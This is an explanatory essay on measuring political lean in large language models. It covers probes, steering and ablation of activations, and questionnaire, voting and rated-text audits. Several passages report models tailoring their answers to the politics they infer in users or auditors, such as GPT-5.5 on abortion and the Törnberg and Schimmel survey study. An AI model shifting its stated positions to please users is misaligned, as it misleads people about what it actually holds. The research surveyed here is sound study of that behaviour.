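# Reading political opinions inside large language models

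## What would it mean for a language model to hold a political opinion?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and they now answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people, according to Timoneda (2026) in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Social scientists have measured the slant of those answers for several years, often with questionnaires written for people. A smaller and newer body of research examines the model's internal workings. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while it reads or writes, search them for a pattern that separates left-wing from right-wing text, and alter that pattern to see whether the model's writing changes. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of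 Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, believed their study was the first to test whether such a pattern runs in a straight line from liberal to conservative.

Papers in this field refer to a model's "political opinions", its "ideology" or its "partisan identity". A pattern in the model's internal numbers is not enough by itself to show that it has any of these. Consider a statement typical of political questionnaires, "taxes should be increased on the rich to provide for the poor", which will be the example here. A model that reads it has to compute something about taxes, and probably something about the kind of person who writes such sentences, whether or not its own answers favour the tax.

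### From words to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits the statement into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises all of them. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers.

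In each layer, attention heads running in parallel first copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each token's numbers separately. Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, so at the word "rich" the model can use "taxes" and "increased" but not "poor", which comes later. Researchers often take their measurements at the last token because only that token can draw on the whole statement.

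Neither step overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Kim and colleagues write as

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} Q_{\ell,h}\,x_{\ell,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\Big(r_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} Q_{\ell,h}\,x_{\ell,h}\Big)$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $x_{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$, and the matrix $Q_{\ell,h}$ maps that output to a vector of the same length as the stream. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the three models in their study, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a researcher has 1,024 heads to examine.

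After the final layer, $L$, the model compares the last token's stream with a stored vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The better the match, the likelier that token is to come next:

$$P(\text{next token} = v) \propto \exp(u_v \cdot r_L)$$

Now add a question to the statement, "Agree or disagree?", and leave room for one word. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

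$$\log \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{disagree})} = (u_{\text{agree}} - u_{\text{disagree}}) \cdot r_L$$

The one-word answer on taxing the rich depends on whether this number is above or below zero. (The formulas leave out a normalisation step.) For a longer answer, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole calculation.

### Finding a direction and pushing along it

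An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. Kim and colleagues use activations from single attention heads, while Tam uses those from the residual stream. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so we can talk about a direction in that space along which some property changes.

The simplest way to find a left–right direction is to use contrastive pairs, two statements on the same topic that take opposite sides. The tax statement might be paired with "taxes on the rich should come down so that they invest more". One method in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues, is to average the activations of all the left-leaning statements and subtract the average of all the right-leaning ones. The idea is older than transformers. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives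 the classic example from word vectors, where the difference between "men" and "women" roughly equals the difference between "king" and "queen".

A linear probe reaches a direction by another route. It is a small classifier, separate from the model, that receives an activation $h$ and never the text. For a left–right label it computes

$$P(\text{left}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. The weights themselves then point along a direction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, liken probing for beliefs to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are contemplating.

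Two interventions test whether a direction affects what the model writes. Steering replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha u$ during writing, where $u$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Ablation removes the part of the activation along the direction; if $u$ has length one, the new activation is $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn categories from the data. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of parts, called SAE features, and rebuilds each activation from the few that are active in it. It is trained without political labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

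Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls "not one hypothesis but a family". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a version in which models encode features as directions, and how far an activation extends along a direction indicates how strongly the feature applies. Kim and colleagues adopt a different claim that is easier to test, in which a linear probe should predict the concept accurately and a more flexible, non-linear probe should do no better. The difference matters for politics because a successful probe shows that a linear boundary in the activations can separate the labels, but only an intervention can begin to show whether the model relies on that boundary.

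### Four things a political signal could be

A probe that returns a high "left" score at the last word of the tax statement may be detecting only the topic. "Parliament will debate taxes on the rich on Tuesday" has the same topic but takes no side, and "taxes should not be increased on the rich to provide for the poor" takes the opposite side in almost the same words. If the left-wing examples in a training set are about poverty and the right-wing examples are about border control, a probe can classify them accurately by topic alone.

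The score may instead track an attributed stance, a position that the model represents as belonging to a text or a speaker. If a statement begins with "the senator argued that", the view is the senator's. The person who pasted in the speech may be a student looking for its weak points, and the model may lean either way or not at all. Direct evidence that models keep track of whose view is whose comes from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories, including one in which a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her knowing. They trained one set of probes to tell whether a sentence about the pitcher was true as far as Noor knew, and another to tell whether it was true for an onlooker who knew everything. Probes on many attention heads could identify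 the onlooker's view. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

A third possibility is that the model holds a guess about the user's politics. Suppose a user writes, "My brother-in-law says taxes should be increased on the rich to provide for the poor. Help me answer him." The statement leans left, but the user probably does not. Models can make such guesses even when the topic isn't political. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that both of the models it tested could reliably tell people's alignment from posts that were not explicitly political. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT tailored its answers to political views that its test personas had never stated. The evidence so far that models represent such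 guesses internally is stronger for other traits. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B for the user's age, gender, education and social class. When users stated such facts at the start of a conversation, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) could still read them from Llama's activations at the end with over 90 percent accuracy, though accuracy on age fell to 67 percent for another model, OLMo.

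Most people would take a model's politics to mean its own leaning, the tendency of its answers to favour one side when nobody has assigned it a role. For example, the question "Should taxes be increased on the rich to provide for the poor?" takes no side and reveals little about the person asking. If we ask it a few hundred times in varied wording and the answers mostly favour the increase, the model has a leaning on the issue, regardless of how a probe would classify the question.

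Timoneda's experiment on six deployed assistants measured both the positions they took and how they judged their users' politics. Scripted users revealed their views over several turns, asked for a direct answer, and finally asked the system to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). On abortion, Google's Gemma declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers but still ordered the users correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned toward legal abortion and also shifted its answers toward the user's views. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, it averaged 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing, 8.40 with strong liberals and 4.82 with strong conservatives. The experiment measured answers rather than activations, but its results rule out treating a model's estimate of its user's politics as a measure of its own position.

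Most published political probes learn attributed stance. Kim and colleagues asked their models for a statement by each of 552 US politicians and trained probes to predict that politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology based on voting records. Hu and colleagues labelled statements left or right. Tam labelled 190,491 tweets with the party of the member of Congress who posted them. None of these labels is based on the answers the model gives for itself. Tam nonetheless concludes that partisan bias belongs to "how these models encode information about their users", which conflates the author of a tweet with the person typing the prompt. Tweets labelled by party cannot show that a model treats the two alike, though it may well do so when users paste in their own words.

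*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) is an exception. It fine-tunes models on left-leaning or right-leaning answers to political questions, then searches for the neurons that govern the stance. The leaning is the model's own, and the researchers know its direction because they trained the model to have it. Different neurons may govern the leaning of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned this way.

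### When the word "opinion" fits

A model's tendency to answer "agree" is a fact about its outputs. Calling one of its internal states an opinion is a stronger claim, roughly that the model represents the tax as a good idea and that this representation helps produce the answers. Philosophers have done more work on the related case of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to some degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

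Coherence applies to opinions with little change. A probe's reading should reverse when someone negates the statement, stay the same when someone paraphrases it, and extend to combinations such as "taxes should be increased on the rich and spending on the poor should rise". Real probes have failed such tests. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-tested a truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell whose data contained "Paris is the capital of France" but no sentence with "not". Its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negations. Even a probe that passes may be tracking something other than opinion, because many other properties are also coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" obeys much the same logic as "this is true". In politics, the obvious alternative is "a Democrat would endorse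 this", which reverses under negation and survives paraphrase about as well as an opinion would.

Uniformity requires the same representation across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers. A model with political opinions would need a common representation of endorsing or rejecting a claim across topics. Most political probes have instead looked for a shared representation of left and right, but holding opinions doesn't require one, since plenty of people want both higher taxes on the rich and tighter borders.

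Use means that the model draws on the state when producing output, in the way a belief should be used. Steering and ablation are the natural tests, but they can leave it unclear what a direction represents. If steering along some direction turns a sceptical paragraph about the tax into a favourable one, the direction could represent "the tax is good" or "this is a text by someone who thinks so", since either would change the output in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is harder to check for beliefs than for grammar, because nobody has a full account of what else affects the output.

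Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition cannot carry over to political opinions. They want a candidate state to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs would help explain why the model performs so well. They restrict the test to settled facts and exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". The tax statement is even less suited to the test, since it says what should happen and no agreed fact would make it correct. In the barista experiment, the all-knowing onlooker has a definite view to compare with Noor's because the story establishes what is in the pitcher, but no such fact determines what an all-knowing onlooker would say about taxing the rich. A probe that predicts lawmakers' scores can be checked for accuracy, but the correct answers are facts about the lawmakers.

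The best substitute is probably to check whether an internal state matches the model's own behaviour. Researchers can find out which side the model favours on each of many topics by questioning it repeatedly, with no role assigned and the order of the options reversed half the time. To count as an opinion, the state should predict the result on each topic, including those where the model departs from its usual political side, which a simple left–right signal would get wrong.

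The formula for agreeing and disagreeing guarantees that some direction at the final layer predicts the one-word answer perfectly. A match there shows only the answer the model is about to give, so the state has to appear in an earlier layer and hold across different ways of asking. There may also be little behavior for the state to match. In Timoneda's conversations with no user identity, five of the six assistants declined to take a position on abortion at least 98 percent of the time.

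### The case that there is only role-play

Some researchers think the search for a model's own opinion is mistaken. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which sets out to measure political bias, calls language models "mere statistical machines" with no intent behind the opinions they voice. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) make the case more carefully in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, where they describe a model as a simulator that can produce endlessly many characters. The characters can appear to have beliefs and preferences, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". Their example is a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object in a game of twenty questions. If the user regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well, so it never had one in mind. Similarly, a model asked for its view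 on the tax statement may produce one that suits the conversation so far, and might have produced another in a different conversation.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested a simple version of this situation. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both. He generated 10,000 short documents, each by a single author, and trained a small network on them without saying who wrote what. A linear probe identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state after five propositions. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first kind of author, the network wrote that author's propositions 89 percent of the time. So a probe can read a direction accurately, and steering along it can change the output, even if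 the system as a whole has no consistent view of anything. In Andreas's view, such beliefs exist only for the individual authors that the model represents in context. Political probing and steering experiments that get the same two results therefore don't yet show that a model as a whole holds a consistent political opinion.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject as invalid the general argument that a model trained to predict text cannot have opinions. They point out that the training goal does not fix how a system achieves it; evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track some truths along the way. Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on the base model, before further training turns it into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, accept that the network resembles an author who can write many characters, but argue that this further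 training refines one of them, the Assistant, to whom one can sensibly attribute beliefs and values. They are unsure how complete this account is. Shanahan has also softened his view of the long run, writing in *Large Language Models* that the present limits could be overcome, "gradually legitimising the more literal ascription of beliefs".

A political audit can leave much of this dispute open. Someone who asks a deployed assistant about taxing the rich gets an answer from its default character, the one that responds when no one has assigned a role. If that character favours the tax in most conversations, the slant reaches users whether or not anything behind the character believes in redistribution. Under the role-play view, though, anyone who reports an internal "opinion" has to show that the state belongs to the default character and that it stays the same across users. The second condition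 is not easy to meet. GPT-5.5's average on abortion moved by more than three and a half points out of ten between users who were strong liberals and users who were strong conservatives.

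## Why look inside a model instead of asking it questions?

Asking a model questions is easy and works even when outsiders can't inspect its internals, so most of what researchers know about the politics of language models comes from their answers. Researchers have the model fill in a questionnaire, vote on real proposals, or write freely for someone else to rate. The responses usually lean left of centre, but the size of the lean, and sometimes its direction, depends on details of the test that have little to do with politics.

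### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a website from 2001. It presents 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site returns two scores between -10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a "consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison" and cites earlier work in which other questionnaires put models on the same side as this test does.

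In September 2026, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured how much the score depends on the way the test is given. They ran eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families through 300 set-ups that varied the language, the instructions, the order of the options and the labels on them (letters or numbers). The models wrote nothing in the main experiment. The researchers read the raw scores $z_1$ to $z_4$ that a model gave the four answer labels as its next token, and turned them into probabilities:

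$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

They then weighted each answer's points by its probability. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The phrasing of the instruction had a detectable effect on both axes in every model except the smallest. In a companion test, models wrote an answer before choosing. A note telling them to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved the social score 0.59 to 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end.

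Answer format can matter even more. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points on the authoritarian side. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this effect by reversing the order and the labels. When Qwen models reasoned and wrote out an answer before choosing, they scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than when they chose directly, although only 12 set-ups per model matched closely enough to compare. The larger models were still left-libertarian on average, so the direction of the lean was more stable than its size. But Debevc and colleagues conclude that running the test once gives an unreliable estimate of a model's position.

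A score near zero can also mislead. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre of the compass, but half of its answers pointed left and half right, as they would if the model ignored the propositions. Many studies turn off the randomness in a model's choice of words. This helps little, because the answers then vary less between repeats but more when the prompt changes slightly.

A model may also infer something from the questionnaire about who is asking. GPT-5.5 changed its answers on abortion to suit its users, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found a similar shift in six models on standard questionnaires. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of 500 strongly partisan survey questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican,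 I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the user was introduced as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93 percent.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models answer by default as if a left-leaning person were asking. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time, and they predicted that this person would prefer the Democratic answer on 75 percent of items. That would explain why introducing the asker as a university researcher changed almost nothing. Some models may have treated the Republican introduction as a request to answer the way a Republican would, in which case the shift was more role-play than flattery. Either way, a model's score without an introduction isn't a fixed property of the model.

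### The forced-choice problem

The objection to making models choose goes back to early 2024, when Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024). Ten of those studies told the model to pick one of the four answers. The researchers also tested prompts that forced a choice, some of which included the words "or I will lose my job". Without any instruction to choose, the four GPT versions they tested gave only one valid answer in total. They read 100 of the invalid answers from all their models and found that 63 argued both sides and only 6 were refusals.

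They then asked two models to write opinion pieces that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B on 23. Neither switched the other way on any proposition. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, found the same tendency in Llama 3, which agreed more when it had to choose from a list and disagreed more when it wrote freely. Acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with whatever the question proposes, probably contributes to this. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives it as a reason to collect written answers too. The objection doesn't depend on these particular models, which are now old, though newer ones may be steadier.

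Suppose a model would normally answer a question about taxing the rich by setting out the case for each side. If it may answer only "agree" or "disagree", it has to pick one, and a tiny difference in probability decides which. Debevc and colleagues' formula has the same limitation, because it divides by the combined probability of the four permitted labels and ignores every other way the model might have begun its answer. A model that gives those labels 1 percent of its probability can get the same score as one that gives them 99 percent. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forcing models to choose between fixed answers. Its own prompts were unfinished sentences, which the model completed with a balanced list of views.

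One reply is that users also force models to choose. A voter with a ballot paper may want a yes or a no, and a program that sorts public comments into "for" and "against" can use only a one-word answer. These users get the forced answer, even if a longer one would have been balanced. This reply is strongest when the test resembles the use. Debevc and colleagues also gave their models a different forced choice, labeling posts as hate speech or not. Assigning political roles could move a compass score by several points, but it accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the probability of the "hate" label, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's forced answer about economic policy is therefore a poor guide to how it will moderate posts.

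### Simulated votes

Votes are useful because the positions of real parties are on record. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) assembled 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told models to pretend to be members of the U.S. House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 measures that had reached the floor of Congress since 2007. They used a method related to DW-NOMINATE to place 42 models and 1,327 legislators on the same map.

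The models spread across most of the gap between Democrats and Republicans on the main party axis. On a second axis, which political scientists associate with civil rights, most were liberal even by Democratic standards. When asked to answer 46 survey questions as ordinary voters, however, every model landed on the Democratic side. The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse.

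Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how consistently each model took one side. They coded each answer as +1 or -1 and computed the variance, which is 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side and 1 for an even split. On the survey, the models averaged 0.60, compared with 0.79 for the median voter, making them more consistent than most people and about as consistent as strong partisans. On floor votes, the models' median was 0.66, compared with 0.19 for members of Congress. A variance of 0.19 means siding with one party about 95 percent of the time, and 0.66 means about 79 percent. The paper describes the models' votes as split roughly 50/50, which fits its figure for Supreme Court cases, 0.99, much better. They suggest that the text of a bill rarely makes clear which side is the liberal one. If so, scattered votes may show only that a model did not identify the liberal side.

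*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found a similar mismatch in Switzerland. On a Swiss voter questionnaire, 66 models leaned left. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real referendums, using the government's summaries, and voted mostly in line with centre and centre-right parties. A model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, though eight models are too few to be sure. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40. Each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, but voting no this often would look conservative on a list of mostly progressive proposals.

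Real votes are also a difficult test because their results are public. GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums, but the prompt included each vote's title and date, so the model may have reproduced some of the results from its training data instead of evaluating the proposals.

### Rated text

Free writing is closer to how people use these systems, and it doesn't force the model to take a side. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations from real ChatGPT logs and put the users' questions to five other models. Three more models judged whether each answer was liberal, conservative or neutral. Between 64 and 81 percent of each model's answers were neutral, and every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones. This is the best evidence here that the left lean doesn't come only from the survey format.

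But it relies heavily on the judges. Their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all three came from companies whose models were being rated. Judges that share a slant could also agree and still be wrong about what counts as neutral.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used a linear probe instead of asking a judge for a left–right rating. For each of 2,464 combinations of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The probe learned to separate the "for" passages from the "against" ones, and then measured where the neutral passages fell between them.

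This probe worked on lists of numbers that three separate embedding models produced from the finished passages, not on the internal activity of the models that wrote them. It could therefore measure the position each passage expressed, as a careful reader might, but could not detect anything the writing model computed and left out of its answer.

The political lean of the neutral passages changed with the language of the prompt. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12 percent. No language produced passages that leaned the same way on every topic. But systematic variation was only 12 percent of the total variation. The other 88 percent was between passages with the same model, language and topic, largely because their prompts were worded differently, so a single passage is weak evidence of a model's political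 position. Part of the language effect may come from the translations, since the study used only one set.

The same study shows how much a rating can depend on the rater. Amayuelas and colleagues used three judge models to rate whether pairs of "for" and "against" passages were equally helpful, using Anthropic's procedure for testing even-handedness. One judge passed 85.9 percent of the pairs and another passed 97.2 percent. The judges' ratings were worst on the same topics: gender, immigration and climate change.

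### What activations could add

If a model selects "agree" for higher taxes on the rich, it may lean that way, but it may also tend to agree with any statement, prefer the option in that position, or be guessing what the user wants to hear. Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing the prompt, as Debevc and colleagues did by reversing the options. It is harder to isolate the effect of a guess about the user, because the model's own account of that guess may not match the computation behind its answer, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. With access to the activations, a researcher could look for a direction that represents the user's politics, ablate it and repeat the questionnaire. If the lean disappeared and the model otherwise worked normally, that would be good evidence that the lean came from accommodating the user.

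Activations might also give an early warning that a model's political behaviour is changing. Röttger and colleagues point out that no finite set of answers can guarantee how a model will behave on the next prompt. A developer could track a well-tested political direction in the activations during training and run more behavioural tests whenever it moved. This would help only if internal changes tend to appear before the answers change, or in cases the questionnaires miss.

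Questionnaires are worst at detecting leanings that a model doesn't express. Gemma never took a position on abortion with Timoneda's scripted users, so its answers could not show which side it would favour if pressed. Its activations might show this, and *The Neutral Mask* reports partisan structure inside a model whose answers are balanced.

Looking inside a model would not replace asking it questions. People read a model's answers, so an internal lean that never changes those answers doesn't affect anyone. Researchers also need the answers to check that a direction means what they think it does. Activations depend on the prompt too, so a reading taken with one wording in one language could be as unrepresentative as a single questionnaire. Outsiders often can't look inside a model at all. Seven of the nine models that Barmettler selected for the Swiss referendums were closed, so only their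 answers could be measured.

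## Can a left–right position be read from a model's activations?

The published evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two studies searched most directly for a single left–right axis. Kim and colleagues gave their models politicians' names, while Tam used politicians' tweets. A linear probe did well in both studies, but names and tweets provide very different clues.

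### A scale made from votes

Training a probe to place politicians from left to right requires a numerical score for each politician. Kim and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE, a method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s to score legislators by their votes in Congress. Voteview, which publishes the scores, compares them in *About the project* to a road map on which legislators with similar voting records are close together.

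The method starts from a table of lawmakers' yea and nay votes. It gives every lawmaker a point on a map and every vote a line that should separate the yeas from the nays, then adjusts the points and lines to fit the recorded votes as well as possible. The map's first dimension runs from about -1, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. It explains 83 percent of the variation in members' votes, according to a figure Kim and colleagues cite.

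The calculation does not use the content of the bills. A senator who votes to raise taxes on the rich moves towards -1 only because the colleagues who vote the same way are already at that end. Researchers named the ends afterwards, and Voteview's *Data* page notes that people often interpret the first dimension as economic liberalism and conservatism. The same page explains that the standard scores assume one fixed position for a whole career. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a guide to the method, cites evidence that party discipline also affects members' scores, and describes the older term "ideal point" as more neutral than "ideology score".

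### One regression for every attention head

Kim and colleagues used all 552 people in the 116th Congress (2019–2021), a count that includes non-voting delegates, members who replaced others midway, and the president. For each person, they asked the model to generate a statement by that "politician in the United States" and supplied the start of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". Only the name differed between prompts. The researchers recorded the output of every attention head at the end of this opening, before the model generated any of the statement.

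In these models, a head's output is a list of 128 numbers. For each head separately, the researchers fitted a ridge regression, which finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - \theta \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the head's output for lawmaker $i$ and $y_i$ is that lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, because 128 weights can fit a few hundred lawmakers partly by luck. On the test described next, the best head in Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.818 without the second term ($\lambda = 0$) and 0.854 with $\lambda = 1$. The fitted weights give the direction for that head.

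The researchers split the lawmakers at random into two halves, trained the probes on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. They scored the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the lawmakers in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these figures to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885.

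Most of the strong heads were in the middle of the network, at around layers 10 to 20 of 32, where researchers often suspect that models handle abstract concepts. In Vicuna, though, five of the ten best heads were in layer 22 or later. The information was also spread across many heads. In Llama, an average over 512 heads, half of the model's heads, still reached 0.848.

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and again got 0.854 for Llama 2, with 0.881 for Llama 3.1 and 0.833 for Qwen 2.5. Using scores from three earlier Congresses, covering 1999 to 2005, gave results between 0.798 and 0.874. The basic result is therefore reliable for models of this size.

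### How much is a correlation of 0.85?

As a control, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, and the correlation fell to about 0.15. It probably stayed above zero because this was the best result from about a thousand heads. With 276 lawmakers in each half, the best of that many probes should score roughly 0.15 by chance.

A tougher comparison is with a probe that detects nothing except party. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and do not overlap on the scale, which is close to the truth for recent Congresses. If a probe separates the parties perfectly, its rank correlation is

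$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,\rho_{\text{within}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the average correlation inside each party. Ordering the members of each party at random would therefore still give 0.75. On the same assumptions, 0.854 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 within parties. That is well above chance, so the heads contain some information about degree, but much of the headline figure could come from party alone.

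The researchers also tested whether the relationship was linear by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, which scored 0.855 on Llama, 0.838 on Mistral and 0.872 on Vicuna. The extra flexibility helped little or not at all, which meets their definition of a linear representation. The test would be stronger with more people, because a flexible probe is unlikely to learn a curve from 276 examples.

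They then altered the scores. Cubing every score keeps the lawmakers in the same order, and the rank correlation in Llama barely changed, at 0.842. But the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.82 to 0.61, so the activations match the spacing of the original scale better than that of the cubed one. Replacing each score $y$ with $\sin(10y)$ scrambles the order, and the correlation dropped to 0.551, still far above the result for shuffled labels. This may be because the scrambled scores keep some information about party. For example, a Democrat at -0.4 becomes 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 becomes -0.96. A linear probe therefore doesn't score highly on every set of labels, but it can partly predict labels that have no sensible political meaning.

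To test how much the name contributes by itself, Nourji prompted the models to reverse the letters of each politician's name, with no mention of politics. The best heads still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores with correlations of 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5. Prompting for a political statement instead raised the correlations by between 0.08 and 0.20. Much of what the original probes detect is apparently what the model associates with a famous name whenever it appears, and only the rest depends on the model preparing to speak for that person.

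### From lawmakers to news outlets and essays

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so a model might have memorised them. Kim and colleagues addressed this by applying their probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets, which have no DW-NOMINATE scores. They prompted each model for a statement from a US news source and began its answer with "[outlet] reported that". They then compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts rate articles together. The average prediction from the 32 best heads correlated with the ratings at 0.798 in Llama, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna.

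Memorised vote scores cannot explain why the probe transfers from politicians to news outlets, because outlets have no vote scores. But outlets do have public reputations, and the training data probably contains many descriptions of Fox News as conservative. The most natural explanation is that the models represent the reputations of both groups on a common left–right scale. Neither prompt mentions an issue, so the transfer doesn't show that the scale also applies to positions on taxes or abortion.

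In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) applied a probe trained on politicians' names to 550 official portraits of members of the 116th Congress. The model, Qwen3-VL, converts patches of a picture into tokens that pass through the same layers as words, so the probe could score each token. A portrait's average score correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. Zhang acknowledges that the model may simply have recognised some of the faces.

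Zhang argues that such transfers show models representing identity, party, ideology and appearance on one shared dimension. If so, there may be no separate "ideology" signal for a better probe to isolate. But the portrait results can't show whether Zhang is right, because a model that recognised a senator could place the picture correctly from the senator's party alone.

Kim and colleagues also tested the probe on essays, using prompts that name no politician. As a model wrote about immigration, abortion or another contested issue, they applied the probe at every token and coloured the text from blue (liberal) to red (conservative). In a Mistral essay on immigration, the passage on how immigrants benefit a country was blue and the passage on the problems they may cause was red. In an essay on abortion, the arguments for a woman's right to choose were blue and those for a ban were red.

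These examples are the study's best evidence that the direction responds to what a text argues as well as to who is speaking, but the researchers leave a systematic evaluation to later work. The liberal passage in the immigration essay is also the cheerful one, so a direction for positive and negative tone might have coloured it similarly. Text about gun rights would be a useful comparison, since favourable sentences about guns usually lean conservative.

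The colour changed within a single balanced essay as the model moved from one side's arguments to the other's. A model's own leaning should not reverse between two paragraphs of the same essay, so the probe was following the position expressed in each passage, which is an attributed stance.

### A probe trained on tweets

Tam objects to vote scores because language models produce talk, and vote scores contain no information about how partisans talk. Tam instead used 190,491 tweets labelled by party, running each through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recording the residual stream at the last token after each layer. Tam then trained a separate logistic regression for each layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

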